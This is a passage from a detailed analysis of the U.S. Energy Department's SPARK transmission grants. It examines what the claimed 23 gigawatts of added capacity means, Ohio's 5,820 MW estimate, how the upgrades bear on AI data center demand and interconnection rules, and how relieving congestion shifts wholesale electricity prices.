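| Colorado expansion, 490 MW | 80% | 18% |
| Three Corners at 1,000 MW | All | 37% |
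| Both of these, 1,490 MW | All | 55% |
| Three Corners at 3,000 MW | All | All |

The West probably had some power to spare, because California was mild and its winter demand is far below its summer peak. But Colorado was also very cold, so much of the power might have had to come from beyond the Rockies, over lines whose capacity is also limited. If those lines were nearly full, the links would have prevented less than the table shows.

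Better local lines would have done less to prevent these cuts, because the whole region was short of power. Local lines did matter where congestion kept plants' power from reaching customers.

The $1.2 billion Colorado expansion would be hard to justify by such emergencies alone. Over four hours, 490 MW would supply about 2,000 megawatt-hours. Planners often value electricity lost in a blackout at around $10,000 per megawatt-hour, so the benefit would be about $20 million. The tie would also have replaced some very expensive power on the days around the blackouts, but most of the project's value would have to come from ordinary trade and shared reserves.

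Neither link would have directly helped the worst-hit area, which was served by the separate Texas grid. That grid cut as much as 20,000 MW, and more than 200 people died in the state during the storm.

### What could run before 2030

Howland reported that the department expects SPARK's projects to come online in "record time". That looks unlikely for either of these links.

Grid United expects to start building Three Corners in 2027 and to open its first phase in 2031. It once hoped to have the line running in 2028, according to Southwest Ledger's *What is Three Corners Connector project?* The four years SPARK allows could run out around January 2031, possibly before the line carries any power.

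Colorado's tie has the better chance. Will Toor, the director of the Colorado Energy Office, said the grant would let Xcel move "on a much faster timescale", Best reports. But the award will take months to finalize (Thakore, 2026, *Colorado, Xcel to receive $250 million federal award*), and Xcel's ten-year plan had no completion date. A similar project in New Mexico suggests a long wait. El Paso Electric has applied to replace a 200 MW converter station from the mid-1980s with one of the same size, and aims to have the replacement ready for summer 2031. Xcel wants a much larger station at a new site. To open it before 2030, Xcel would have to turn a concept into a working converter in less than four years.

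Bigger increases in transfer capacity between East and West would come later still. Links that the department is backing could together add about 5,800 MW to today's 1,320 MW, based on the 440% increase reported in *DOE-funded transmission projects could boost East-West transfer capacity 440%* (Howland, 2026). Much of that increase would probably come from outside SPARK, since the Wyoming Intertie and the planned North Plains Connector have a combined capacity of 4,800 MW. The North Plains Connector won't open before 2032, according to Canary Media's *This novel power line could link 3 grids across 3 time zones*.

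## What the 23 gigawatts measures

The Energy Department does not appear to have published how it calculated the 23-gigawatt figure. It gives the total on its program page with no breakdown by project, line or technology. Officials most likely added up estimates from the 31 winning applications, and those estimates may not all measure the same thing.

In the U.S. Department of Energy's *SPARK Informational Webinar*, officials said they wanted physical upgrades to increase "power-carrying or transfer capability" by 50 percent. Power-carrying capability is how much power a single line can carry, which depends on its wires and substation equipment. Transfer capability, or transfer capacity, is how much power the network can move between two areas, which also depends on the neighboring lines. An applicant with new wires could apparently report either. The department also wanted to know, where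 applicable, how many more megawatts a project would deliver in critical hours, which is a stricter test.

### One upgrade, several totals

Suppose a group of power plants sends electricity to a city by way of a substation halfway along the route. One line runs from the plants to the substation and another from the substation to the city, and each can carry 600 MW. A utility rewires both lines so that each can carry 900 MW. Leaving aside line failures, there are several ways to count what the project added:

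| What is counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Increases in the two line ratings, added together | 600 MW |
| Extra power that can travel from the plants to the city | 300 MW |
| New power plants that could connect | 300 MW or more |
| Electricity generated by the project itself | None |

All the power has to pass through both lines, so the city gains 300 MW even though the ratings rise by a total of 600 MW. With three substations along the route instead of one, the same wires would count as four lines and the rating increases would total 1,200 MW, but the city would still gain only 300 MW.

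The figure for new plants is harder to determine. Before a plant can connect, the grid operator studies whether its output would overload any lines, and the developer may have to wait or pay for upgrades. The rewired route has room for a 300 MW gas plant that runs all day, or for a 300 MW gas plant and a 300 MW solar farm if the gas plant runs mainly after dark. In the second case, an official who counted plants would report 600 MW, although the plants would still have to be built and the route could carry only 300 MW more at any moment.

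### When gains add up and when they don't

Both increases in the example can be useful at once, depending on where the demand and the power plants are. A town at the halfway substation might use 300 MW more from the first line while a plant there sends 300 MW more to the city over the second. The upgrade would then serve 600 MW of additional demand.

For lines that run side by side, the single-failure rule limits the gain. Suppose three identical lines supply a city, each with a rating of 400 MW, so the operator can send at most 800 MW. A utility then raises the ratings to 600 MW, one line at a time:

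| Lines upgraded | Total increase in ratings | Extra power the city can receive |
|---|---|---|
| One | 200 MW | None |
| Two | 400 MW | None |
| Three | 600 MW | 400 MW |

If two lines have been upgraded and one of them fails, one upgraded line and one old line remain. Power would still divide evenly between them, so the old line would limit the pair to 800 MW.

A sum of ratings can also understate how much more power the grid can deliver. In the triangle of lines described earlier, the weak line from the town to the city carried a third of the power and reached its 100 MW limit when the plants sent 300 MW in total. Raising its rating by 50 MW would let the plants send 450 MW, an increase of 150 MW, or three times the increase in the rating. Engineers therefore need a model of the surrounding network to calculate deliverable power from ratings.

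Gains from dynamic line rating (DLR) also depend on the hour. For example, sensors on a 400 MW line might show that it can carry an extra 160 MW in a quarter of the year's hours, an extra 60 MW in half of them, and nothing extra in the remaining quarter, which includes the hottest and stillest afternoons. The applicant could report a maximum gain of 160 MW, an average gain of 70 MW, or no gain in the hours that matter most.

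Adding gains from projects that are far apart is more reasonable. Ohio and Tennessee can both use their upgrades at the same time without interfering with each other. But 23 GW is then the sum of many local improvements, and no operator could send that much additional power from one part of the country to another.

### Ohio's 5,820 megawatts

One project in Ohio may account for about a quarter of the national total. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) estimated that the state's upgrades can add "the equivalent of 5,820 megawatts of capacity", according to *DeWine Announces $273 Million U.S. DOE Grant to Upgrade Ohio's Electric Grid*.

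The $273 million in that headline is the whole cost of the project. The Vindicator's *Ohio's electric infrastructure to get $273M upgrade* (2026) reports that the department is providing $136 million and Ohio's utilities are paying $137 million. An even split would be $136.5 million each, which explains why the federal share appears as $136 million in one place and $137 million in another. PUCO had asked for no more than $150 million, according to its April newsletter, *Excavation situations* (2026), so it could hardly have won $273 million.

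Ohio would therefore supply 25 percent of the program's capacity with about 7 percent of its federal money. Including the utilities' share, the project would cost $47 per added kilowatt, compared with an average of about $290 for the rest of the program.

The governor's announcement doesn't explain how PUCO reached its number. It mentions a report on advanced transmission technologies that PUCO issued on February 26, 2026, under a 2025 state law. Some of the estimates may have come from that report, but it came out two weeks before the department invited SPARK applications, and the 5,820 MW refers to upgrades that the grant would fund. French (2026), PUCO's chair, told a state Senate committee in March that the report encouraged using "all tools in the toolbox," but she cautioned that regulators have to judge case by case whether a technology would be worth its cost. A single statewide figure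 can't show whether an upgrade would be worth its cost on a particular line.

The calculation behind the 5,820 MW is more likely to be in PUCO's application. Ohio's consumer advocate has urged regulators to require that applications for Grid Innovation money be filed publicly, according to CityBeat, a Cincinnati news outlet. A public filing would let outside engineers check which lines PUCO counted and whether it modeled failures on the network.

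PUCO's concept paper proposed advanced conductors, power flow control and DLR. A rough calculation for new wires alone suggests that 5,820 MW is believable as a sum of increases in line ratings. At the Tennessee Valley Authority's cost of about $1.3 million per mile, $273 million would rewire about 210 miles. The carbon-core wires described earlier add about 319 MW to the rating of a 230 kV line if voltage and current stay in step. Rewiring seven 30-mile lines would therefore add about 2,200 MW in total, while rewiring twenty-one 10-mile lines would add about 6,700 MW.

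PUCO probably got the 23 gigawatts by adding up gains on individual lines. If the figure were an increase in transfer capacity, Ohio would be getting much more than Indiana for less money. Indiana's project, which officials do describe as an increase in transfer capacity, would add between 2,000 and 4,000 MW for at least $350 million. Ohio could get that much more if its grid has some bottlenecks that are unusually cheap to fix.

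The governor's announcement goes further and says the upgrades would be "effectively displacing the need to build additional power plants or transmission lines". That could be true where a bottleneck keeps an existing plant from running at full output. But French told the senators in March that Ohio needs new generation, and that data centers in the region were adding demand faster than developers were adding plants. She also cited nine Ohio projects, with 3,363 MW of generating capacity, that the regional grid operator had chosen for faster study. Better lines could help carry those plants' power to customers, but they can't replace the plants when the whole region is short of power.

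### How the other projects describe their gains

Officials have given capacity figures for at least three other projects, and the descriptions differ:

| Project | Added capacity | What the figure describes | Total cost | Cost per added kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 5,820 MW | "Equivalent" grid capacity | $273 million | $47 |
| Indiana | 2,000–4,000 MW | Transfer capacity between two regional grids | At least $350 million | At least $88–$175 |
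| Tennessee Valley Authority | About 1,900 MW | Transmission capacity | $159.7 million | $84 |
| Colorado | 490 MW | Larger tie between the eastern and western grids | $1.2 billion | About $2,450 |
| All 31 projects | Over 23,000 MW | "Electricity capacity" | $5.25 billion | About $228 |

These four projects account for roughly 10,200 to 12,200 MW, about half the total. The Three Corners Connector in Oklahoma and Colorado could add up to 3,000 MW, depending on the line's size and whether the department counts all of it.

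The Colorado figure is among the easiest to interpret because operators control how much power crosses the tie, and its capacity doesn't depend on the wind. It is also by far the most expensive capacity in the table, but a megawatt there may be worth more than one in Ohio because the tie links two grids that can otherwise exchange very little power.

### The 16 million homes

The Associated Press reported that the added capacity would be enough for 16 million homes. That works out to about 1.44 kilowatts per home. A household that uses 900 kWh a month draws 1.23 kilowatts on average, so the comparison is sound for average use. At that rate, 23 GW would cover nearly 19 million homes.

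However, the grid has to meet peak demand. On a hot afternoon, air conditioning can raise a home's electricity use to several times its average. If homes in a hot region drew 4 kilowatts each at the peak, 23 GW would cover fewer than 6 million of them.

Either number also holds only if plants have the power to send and every added megawatt can reach a home. Supplying 23 GW around the clock for a year would take about 200 billion kWh of generation, and the SPARK projects won't generate any of it. The comparison to 16 million homes gives a sense of scale, but those homes already have electricity and won't be new customers.

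### Cost per kilowatt

The program would spend about $83 in federal money, and about $228 in total, for each kilowatt it is expected to add. By comparison, French cited a planned 10 GW gas power plant in Piketon, Ohio, that would cost $33 billion, or $3,300 per kilowatt. The upgrades' total cost per kilowatt looks less than one-fourteenth of that.

The two prices are for different things, though, because upgraded lines only carry power that plants generate. A city that needs another 200 MW on summer afternoons could upgrade the lines into the city for about $46 million at the program's average cost, or build a local plant for $660 million at the Piketon price. The upgrade is enough only if distant plants have 200 MW to spare on those afternoons. Otherwise someone has to build a plant anyway, and putting it at the far end of the lines would bring the total to about $706 million.

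The $228 per kilowatt also depends on what the 23 GW means. If only a quarter of it could be delivered when demand is highest, each useful kilowatt would cost about $913. That is still well below the Piketon plant's cost per kilowatt, so the upgrades could be good value even if 23 GW is far too high. They would still need spare generation to supply the power.

In other ways, the cost per kilowatt makes the program look worse than it is. PPL's project in Pennsylvania would cost at least $143 million. If it adds about 180 MW, the gain estimated earlier for a line that just meets the department's standard, each kilowatt would cost about $800. But PPL is probably also replacing old towers, and customers would have had to pay for many of those eventually.

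### Claims from earlier rounds

The department has mixed different kinds of capacity before. In August 2024 it announced eight projects under GRIP, the program that SPARK continues, and said they would add nearly 13 GW of grid capacity, "including 4,800 megawatts (MW) of offshore wind" (U.S. Department of Energy, *Biden-Harris Administration Invests $2.2 Billion in the Nation's Grid*, 2024). About 4,300 MW more was to come from two new transmission lines. The total therefore included both the output of wind farms that might connect to the grid and the amount of power that new lines could carry.

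Matching funds for that round were about $7.8 billion, according to the trade outlet Construction Dive. Utility Dive reported that the department selected another 38 projects in October 2024 and said they would increase transmission capacity by more than 7.5 GW.

| Announcement | Federal money | Total investment | Claimed capacity | Federal cost per kilowatt | Total cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
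| August 2024 | $2.2 billion | About $10 billion | Nearly 13 GW | About $170 | About $770 |
| October 2024 | Nearly $2 billion | Over $4.2 billion | Over 7.5 GW | About $270 | About $560 |
| SPARK, September 2026 | $1.9 billion | $5.25 billion | Over 23 GW | About $83 | About $228 |

SPARK's claimed capacity per federal dollar is two to three times as high as in the 2024 rounds. Some of that increase is probably real, because the earlier rounds also paid for projects such as long new lines, buried cables, energy storage and microgrids (small local grids that can run on their own), while SPARK concentrates on getting more capacity from existing lines. But a change in how applicants counted capacity could produce the same increase, and the published totals don't show how much comes from each.

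The department doesn't appear to have published a check of the 2024 figures, and much of that capacity can't have been built yet. The North Plains Connector, one of the two new lines in the August round, won't open before 2032. California's line upgrade, part of the same 13 GW, lost its grant.

The department plans to collect data from SPARK projects and earlier GRIP awards to measure their benefits, according to its *Notice of Funding Opportunity Part 1*. The most useful data would show how much power could cross each bottleneck before and after the work, in the same weather and with the same allowance for a line failure. Since projects can take up to four years, complete results may not be available until 2031 or later.

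## What the upgrades can do for AI data centers

Developers can build a data center faster than utilities can supply it with power. The studies, approvals and wiring for the grid connection have been taking years, while construction takes 12 to 18 months, according to an investor newsletter, *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill* (Gayed, 2026). The SPARK upgrades can shorten the wait for a connection where full transmission lines cause it. They can do little for a site that needs a new substation or a region short of power plants.

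### From a request to a connection

Procedures differ between utilities, but most large data centers go through six steps:

1. The developer tells the utility where it wants to build, how much power it needs and when.
2. Engineers add the data center to a computer model of the grid. They simulate the hours of highest demand, then repeat the test with one line, transformer or generator out of service at a time.
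3. They list the lines that would overload, the places where voltage would sag and any shortage of generation.
4. The utility works out which upgrades would fix these problems, how long they would take and what they would cost.
5. The developer signs a contract and posts a financial guarantee, in case the data center never opens. From January 2027, Dominion Energy in northern Virginia will require 14-year contracts from customers above 25 MW, Utility Dive reports.
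6. The utility builds the upgrades, tests the connection and turns on the power, often in stages. In Texas, 17 large projects that planned to start up in late 2026 would take about five years to reach their full demand of 6.6 GW.

A SPARK project can help before it is complete. Once a utility has a firm date for a stronger line, engineers can include that line in their model, which shortens the list of problems in step 3. The data center may still have to wait for the line, but not for a separate upgrade that nobody has designed yet.

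Suppose a developer wants 300 MW for a data center in an area where the lines can safely bring in 1,000 MW and existing demand peaks at 850 MW. That leaves 150 MW, half of what the data center needs. Raising the lines' limit by a quarter, to 1,250 MW, would leave enough for all of it. But if the local substation's transformers have only 100 MW to spare, the data center can't draw more than that until the utility installs new ones.

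| What the study finds | Would more transfer capacity help? |
|---|---|
| Lines into the area would overload | Yes |
| The area is short of power, but plants elsewhere have some to spare | Yes, if the stronger lines lead to those plants |
| Every region within reach is short of power at the same hours | No |
| Voltage would sag near the site | Rarely, without equipment that supports the voltage |
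| The substation's transformers are too small | No |
| No high-voltage line reaches the site | No |

A shortage of generation is a growing obstacle. PJM, the grid operator for 13 Midwestern and Mid-Atlantic states, is preparing for data centers to drive a 30 GW increase in demand by 2030, according to ENR's *Grid Operator PJM Interconnection Aims Changes to Speed New Capacity Adds*. Power companies have applied to connect 811 new projects there, totaling 220 GW, but those projects also need studies and upgrades. In July, PJM opened a fast track for up to ten large power projects a year. It aims to offer each a connection agreement within ten months, according to The Electricity Forum's *PJM Opens Fast Track for Large Generation to Ease Transmission Bottlenecks*.

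The owner of a new plant must then build it. Utility Dive reports that equipment shortages have stretched the wait for new gas plants to at least several years.

### How much power data centers want

Goldman Sachs forecast in May 2026 that US data centers would need 66 GW in 2027, up from 31 GW in 2025. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had projected in December 2024 that they would use 325 to 580 billion kWh in 2028, an average of 37 to 66 GW. Goldman's forecast reaches the top of the laboratory's range a year sooner, although Goldman may be counting peak demand rather than the average.

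The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, expects summer peak demand to rise 24 percent in ten years, mostly because of data centers. The Southwest Power Pool expects its peak to grow from 56 GW to 105 GW by 2035, with part of the increase coming from other industries, according to Energy Central's *Southwest Power Pool approves accelerated large load interconnection policy*.

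Requests from developers add up to far more than any of these forecasts. In Texas, requests had reached about 474 GW by August, more than five times the highest demand the state's main grid has ever served. Data centers made up about 90 percent of that total.

Many of those projects will never open. A company that needs 500 MW may ask five utilities for it and build wherever it gets power first, so its requests add a total of 2,500 MW to the queues. Other developers ask for power before they have a tenant or the money to build, because a place in the queue can make their land more valuable.

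Even a small fee can shorten the queue of large projects seeking power. American Electric Power's Ohio utility began charging between $10,000 and $100,000 to study a large project, and said its forecast of large loads then fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. That 17 GW drop is about three-quarters of the capacity that SPARK would add nationwide. Ohio's manufacturers say the forecast is still too high.

Forecasts that utilities have already adjusted may also be inflated. Grid Strategies, a consulting firm, judged that utilities' combined forecast of about 90 GW of data center demand in 2030 was roughly 25 GW too high. The Texas governor has paused new data center connections while the grid operator audits hundreds of proposals, which it aims to finish by December 10. The Energy Department has urged regulators to track projects that developers delay, shrink or cancel, according to *DOE presses PJM on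 ratepayer protections from large load costs* (Howland, 2026).

### The 23 gigawatts beside the forecasts

The Edison Electric Institute, the trade association for investor-owned utilities, publishes another count. Its September list of publicly announced projects, mainly data centers and large factories, came to more than 71 GW (EEI (2026) calls it only part of its members' pipeline). SPARK's 23 GW looks large or tiny depending on which figure stands next to it:

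| Measure of demand | Size | 23 GW as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| PJM's expected growth by 2030 | 30 GW | 77% |
| Growth in US data center demand, 2025–2027 | 35 GW | 66% |
| Southwest Power Pool's expected growth by 2035 | 49 GW | 47% |
| Announced large projects of investor-owned utilities | 71 GW | 32% |
| Requests in Texas | 474 GW | 5% |

The growth in national data center demand is the most useful of these because it leaves out most of the speculative requests. At Goldman's pace of 35 GW in two years, data centers would use up 23 GW in about 16 months, even if they got all of it and every megawatt were available at peak demand. If only a quarter were available then, they would use it up in four months. SPARK would therefore add a significant amount of capacity, but it would not keep up with the growth for long.

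The comparison can't show how many data centers the program will connect, because the 23 GW is probably a sum of gains on separate lines, and extra capacity on a line in Ohio doesn't help a data center in Texas.

### PPL's pipeline

PPL expects extreme growth, with peak demand that could be five times as high by 2032. Its peak is now roughly 7 GW, so that would mean adding about 28 GW, more than SPARK is expected to add nationwide.

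The two data centers that started up in PPL's territory in 2026 and the six under construction are the firmest part of that forecast. In August, PPL reported electric service agreements for about 20.7 GW of data center load. An agreement is better evidence than a request because the customer has usually accepted some financial obligation, but Utility Dive still describes this load as "potential". FirstEnergy's utilities in the same state reported contracts for nearly 1 GW. The gap may partly reflect differences in what the companies count.

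If PPL's SPARK project raises the Montour line's capacity by about 180 MW, as estimated earlier, the increase would equal less than 1 percent of the 20.7 GW in this pipeline. That could supply one fairly large data center, provided the rest of the route and the local substation could handle the load. PPL will need new lines, transformers and substations to supply most of the others. It has proposed one such line to a data center site in Union County.

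State policy may slow some of PPL's data center customers. In August, Governor Josh Shapiro offered faster permits to data centers that meet certain standards, including using electricity from new power plants in their own part of PJM's territory. Nearby plants would put less strain on long-distance lines, but they have to be built first, and local lines would still have to carry their output.

### How far the program aims at data centers

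Speed to Power, the initiative that includes SPARK, has a stated aim of supplying power for AI. When the Department of Energy launched the initiative, it asked for information on multi-gigawatt generation and grid projects, and the replies helped shape SPARK, according to Perkins Coie's *DOE Launches $1.9 Billion SPARK Funding Opportunity To Modernize the Grid*. A department presentation on the initiative describes an interactive map of power plants, power lines, pipelines and fiber-optic cables, meant to help developers choose sites for data centers and other large loads.

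The initiative is also meant to prevent blackouts. On its Speed to Power page, the department cites its July 2025 warning that blackouts could become up to 100 times as frequent by 2030 if reliable plants keep closing and aren't replaced. More transfer capacity serves both purposes until the new demand uses it up.

Data centers are less prominent in SPARK's own rules, which mention "new large loads" only in the Grid Innovation category. The four state agencies that won a combined $810 million probably account for nearly all of that category's $862 million.

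PPL's $71.5 million grant probably came from the Grid Resilience category. As a private utility, PPL could not have led a Grid Innovation application, and the grant is larger than the department expected to give any Smart Grid project. The Grid Resilience description focuses on disruptions and the capacity of existing lines. It doesn't mention data centers, although PPL is among the recipients with the most demand from them. No selected project appears to name a data center as the intended user of its new capacity.

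### Which would be ready first

A developer who broke ground in January 2027 could finish a data center between January and July 2028. A SPARK project that started at the same time and used all 48 months would finish in January 2031, up to three years later. A utility could rewire a line in the same 12 to 18 months as the data center, but only if it already had the design, permits and materials. Sensors and switching software could be ready well before the data center.

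Wright's hope for gains before the winter of 2026–27 was optimistic. The department expected to sign agreements as late as January, and a utility that waited for its agreement before ordering sensors would probably miss most of the winter. Sensors that start working in time may add less capacity than their owners expect on lines whose ratings already account for cold air. Switching software is more likely to help that winter because it needs little new hardware.

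### New federal rules for large loads

Federal regulators are also trying to shorten the wait by changing how grid operators study large customers. In October 2025, Wright directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to consider national rules for customers above 20 MW. FERC then asked for comments on whether data centers that agree to cut their power use at times should get faster studies, possibly within 60 days.

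On June 18, 2026, FERC instead took a regional approach, ordering the six grid operators it oversees to justify their existing rules for large loads or propose new ones. It defined a large load as a new customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kV. It encouraged studies lasting 60 to 90 days and rising financial commitments to discourage speculative requests, according to Wilson and Li (2026) in *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads*.

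The orders also cover the technologies that SPARK pays for. FERC wants grid operators to consider advanced conductors, dynamic line ratings and power flow control whenever they study a large load. An operator that chooses a conventional upgrade should show why these options wouldn't work, or wouldn't be cheaper or faster. If FERC enforces this, data center requests could lead to the same kinds of upgrades without a federal grant.

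All six grid operators filed proposals between November 13 and 19. PJM wants to study large loads and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Gayed reports that the review would take about half as long as PJM's current process, and that the Midcontinent Independent System Operator proposed a nonrefundable $250,000 application fee.

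Some large customers oppose PJM's plan. Miller (2026), writing for an association of corporate energy buyers, argues in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* that the joint review would slow connections for both power plants and customers. That could happen if a large plant dropped out partway through and engineers had to redo the results for everyone else. But if studies are separate, a data center can pass its own study and then find that the region has no power for it.

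FERC normally has 60 days to act on such filings, so its first decisions should come around mid-January 2027. It may not accept the filings in full. In October, it rejected most of an earlier PJM plan to cut power to large loads that lacked matching new generation. FERC found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026).

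The June orders apply only to the regional operators, although FERC left its wider proceeding open for possible action elsewhere, according to the law firm White & Case. About a third of Americans live outside the regional operators' territories, including customers of the Tennessee Valley Authority. A data center that wants to use the capacity from the authority's SPARK project will therefore go through the authority's own process.

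### Data centers that can cut back

Utilities build lines and plants for the few hours of highest demand, so a data center that uses less power in those hours needs less new equipment. In the earlier example, the area's lines could bring in 1,000 MW, existing customers used up to 850 MW, and the data center wanted 300 MW. The total exceeds the limit only when existing customers use more than 700 MW. If they exceed 700 MW for 200 hours a year, by an average of 50 MW, the data center would have to give up about 10,000 MWh, or 0.4 percent of what it would use in a year at full power. The utility could then connect it without upgrading the lines.

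Researchers at Duke University applied this idea to the country's largest grids in 2025 and estimated that they could take on 76 GW of new load if the new customers gave up an average of 0.25 percent of their yearly electricity. That is more than three times SPARK's 23 GW. But the researchers compared demand with the peak demand the grids already serve, and did not test whether individual lines could deliver the power. A data center behind a full line might have to cut back much more often.

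Flexible data centers can also free capacity that operators hold back in case a line fails. Suppose two 230 kV lines with ordinary Drake wires supply an area, and each can carry 360 MW when the air is at 25°C. Under the single-failure rule, the operator can send only 360 MW in total. If a 100 MW data center could reliably shut off within five minutes, the operator might send 460 MW. After a failure, the remaining line would carry all 460 MW for up to five minutes and warm from about 49°C to 65°C. It would take about nine minutes to reach its 75°C limit.

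PJM's November proposal has a similar five-minute rule. According to Gayed, data centers that accepted faster but less certain service would have to cut their power use within five minutes of an order. A data center that missed one order would be suspended from the service for 120 days, and it would lose the service if it missed a second.

Tests suggest that AI data centers can cut their power use quickly. Operators can pause the training of a model or send users' requests to a data center in another region. In a British test, software from the company Emerald AI cut an AI system's power use by more than a third in under a minute. In Oregon, it cut a data center's use by 20 percent in simulated weather emergencies. Emerald AI says that demonstrations led by the Electric Power Research Institute, a research group with many utility members, have achieved cuts of 40 percent.

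Those results come partly from a company that sells the software, and short tests don't show what a data center would do during a week of extreme cold. Even a 40 percent cut would fall short in the example above, because the data center would have to halve its demand when existing customers used 850 MW. It would need batteries or generators to make up the difference.

Utilities also doubt that data centers will reduce their power use when asked. Portland General Electric's data center manager told Utility Dive that the usual bill credits are too small to make companies interrupt such profitable work. Silicon Valley Power, a California utility, insists on controlling the breaker that can disconnect a flexible customer. Data center companies resist this because a sudden loss of power could damage expensive hardware.

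A sudden cut in demand can endanger the grid too. On July 22, 2026, a fault on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia caused data centers to disconnect themselves, removing about 3,800 MW of demand. Voltage and frequency swung widely, and PJM needed nine minutes to bring supply and demand back within its limits. Flexible data centers would therefore have to reduce their demand quickly but in a controlled way, and stay connected through ordinary faults.

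The Electric Power Research Institute, the chipmaker Nvidia, Emerald AI and their partners planned to open a 96 MW data center in Manassas, Virginia, in late 2026 to test flexible computing at full scale. Developers may accept limits on their power use if the alternative is a long wait. Steven Carlini of Schneider Electric, which sells power equipment to data centers, said that companies would take 80 percent of a data center's power if the alternative were none.

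## How relieving congestion changes electricity prices

When a utility relieves congestion on a transmission line, the wholesale price of power can fall for everyone in the area the line delivers power to. Much of the buyers' saving is revenue that power plants lose, and the saving in fuel and other running costs can be far smaller. A large new customer can raise the price back to its earlier level.

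### How a full line splits the price

Most Americans live in regions where a grid operator runs an organized electricity market. Power plants offer their output at a price, and the operator's software picks the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading a line. The software also sets a price for each place on the network, equal to the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour (MWh) there. Every plant at that place earns that price, even if it offered to sell for less.

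The Department of Energy's *National Transmission Needs Study* (2026) explains that when no transmission line is full, electricity prices differ between places only because some energy is lost as heat. When a line is full, prices on its two sides also diverge, because one more MWh on the receiving side has to come from a plant there.

Suppose area A has plenty of plants that can generate power for $30 per MWh. A line that can carry 1,000 MW connects it to area B, which needs 3,000 MW. Plants in B offer 1,800 MW at $45 and additional power at $60. The line and the $45 plants together supply 2,800 MW, so the last 200 MW must come from the $60 plants. That makes the price $60 for all 3,000 MW in B, while the price in A stays at $30.

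During two hot spells in September 2026, transmission line limits kept available power in some parts of PJM from reaching congested zones in Washington, Maryland and Virginia, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Reviews September Hot Weather Operations* (2026).

### Who gains from a stronger line

Now suppose the line's owner raises its limit by 25 percent, to 1,250 MW. B then needs only 1,750 MW from its own plants. The $45 plants can supply all of it, so the price falls to $45.

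| Each hour | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What buyers in B pay | $180,000 | $135,000 | −$45,000 |
| Congestion revenue | $30,000 | $18,750 | −$11,250 |
| What B's plants earn above their running costs | $27,000 | $0 | −$27,000 |
| Cost of producing B's power | $123,000 | $116,250 | −$6,750 |

Congestion revenue is the difference between what the operator charges buyers in B for imported power and what it pays the plants in A. Before the upgrade, this was $30 per MWh on 1,000 MWh, or $30,000.

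Buyers save $45,000 an hour, but producing the power costs only $6,750 less, because power at $30 replaces 200 MW of $60 power and 50 MW of $45 power. The other $38,250 is a transfer to buyers from B's plants and from whoever was receiving the congestion revenue.

The choice of measure can decide whether a project goes ahead. Texas tests proposed lines by both the saving in production costs and the saving to consumers, according to the consulting firm E3's report *Congestion Cost Savings Test for Economic Transmission* (2024). If B's line were full for 500 hours a year, the upgrade would save $3.4 million in production costs and $22.5 million for consumers. If the upgrade cost $10 million a year, it would fail the production-cost test but pass the consumer test.

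The transfer may not last, either. The owners of B's plants used the $27,000 to help pay for building and maintaining them. If the price stays low, some may close their plants or demand more money to keep them available.

A smaller upgrade might not change the price. If it added 100 MW to the line instead of 250, B would still need 100 MW from the $60 plants. Production would cost $3,000 less an hour, but the price in B would remain $60.

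Relieving congestion can raise prices for customers in the exporting area. If the extra 250 MW had to come from plants in A that cost $35 to run, A's price would rise to $35, and customers there, who use 2,000 MW, would pay $10,000 more an hour. The Department of Energy reports that in 2023, congestion within California raised average day-ahead prices around San Francisco and San Diego but lowered them in Southern California Edison's territory. Stronger lines could therefore raise prices for Edison's customers. One area rarely bears all the losses over a whole year, though, because the cheaper end of a line often changes with the weather and the time of day.

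### When a data center takes up the room

A 200 MW data center then opens in B. Demand rises to 3,200 MW and the line still brings in 1,250 MW, so B's plants have to supply 1,950 MW. The $45 plants can provide only 1,800 MW of that, so the price returns to $60. Even a 60 MW data center would have raised the price to $60, because the upgrade left only 50 MW of the $45 power unused.

The upgrade still cuts the cost of producing B's power by $7,500 an hour, because B needs only 150 MW from the $60 plants instead of 400 MW. But this saving doesn't lower the price. It goes into congestion revenue, which rises to $37,500 an hour. Households in B benefit only if they get that money back.

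### Where the congestion revenue goes

California's grid operator, CAISO, says congestion revenue usually goes back to the customers who pay for the transmission lines. If B's buyers got back all of their congestion revenue in proportion to their use, their net price would be $50 per MWh before the upgrade, $38.75 after it and about $48.28 once the data center opened.

Operators generally return the money through financial rights. The holder of a 1 MW right from A to B receives the difference between the two prices, which is $30 an hour before the upgrade. Utilities can hold these rights for their customers or receive the proceeds when the operator auctions them. If traders buy the rights for less than the rights pay out, customers lose the difference. The Department of Energy estimates that California customers lost $117 million this way in 2022 and $59 million in 2023.

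The loss in PJM is much larger. Customers there recovered only 55.7 percent of congestion charges in the planning year that ended in May 2026, leaving them $2.2 billion short, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge*. PJM's independent market monitor, whose report the article summarizes, blames the shortfall on flaws in the market for these rights.

The less congestion revenue customers get back, the more they gain when congestion falls. In the example, the upgrade saves B's buyers $33,750 an hour if they had been receiving all of that revenue, and the full $45,000 if they had been receiving none.

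### What a region pays to secure supply

Upgrades can also affect the price of capacity, which is a plant's promise to be available when the grid needs it most. PJM buys most of its capacity in auctions held well in advance. It sets a capacity requirement for each of 16 zones, some nested inside others, and limits how much of that capacity each zone can import. A zone that reaches its import limit must buy more from local plants, so its price can rise above the rest of the region's. A stronger line can raise the limit and lower the zone's price.

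In the latest auction, in July 2026, every zone paid $325 per megawatt per day, the maximum that federal regulators allowed, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). PJM still fell 6,831 MW short of the capacity it wanted for the year beginning in June 2028. The whole region was short of plants, so moving power more easily between zones would not have lowered the price.

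An upgrade at PJM's border could help with such a shortage if plants on the other side had capacity to sell. Indiana's SPARK project would strengthen a connection across that border. But even if the project had let PJM import another 4,000 MW of capacity, the most officials expect, PJM would still have been about 2,800 MW short, and the price would probably have stayed at the maximum.

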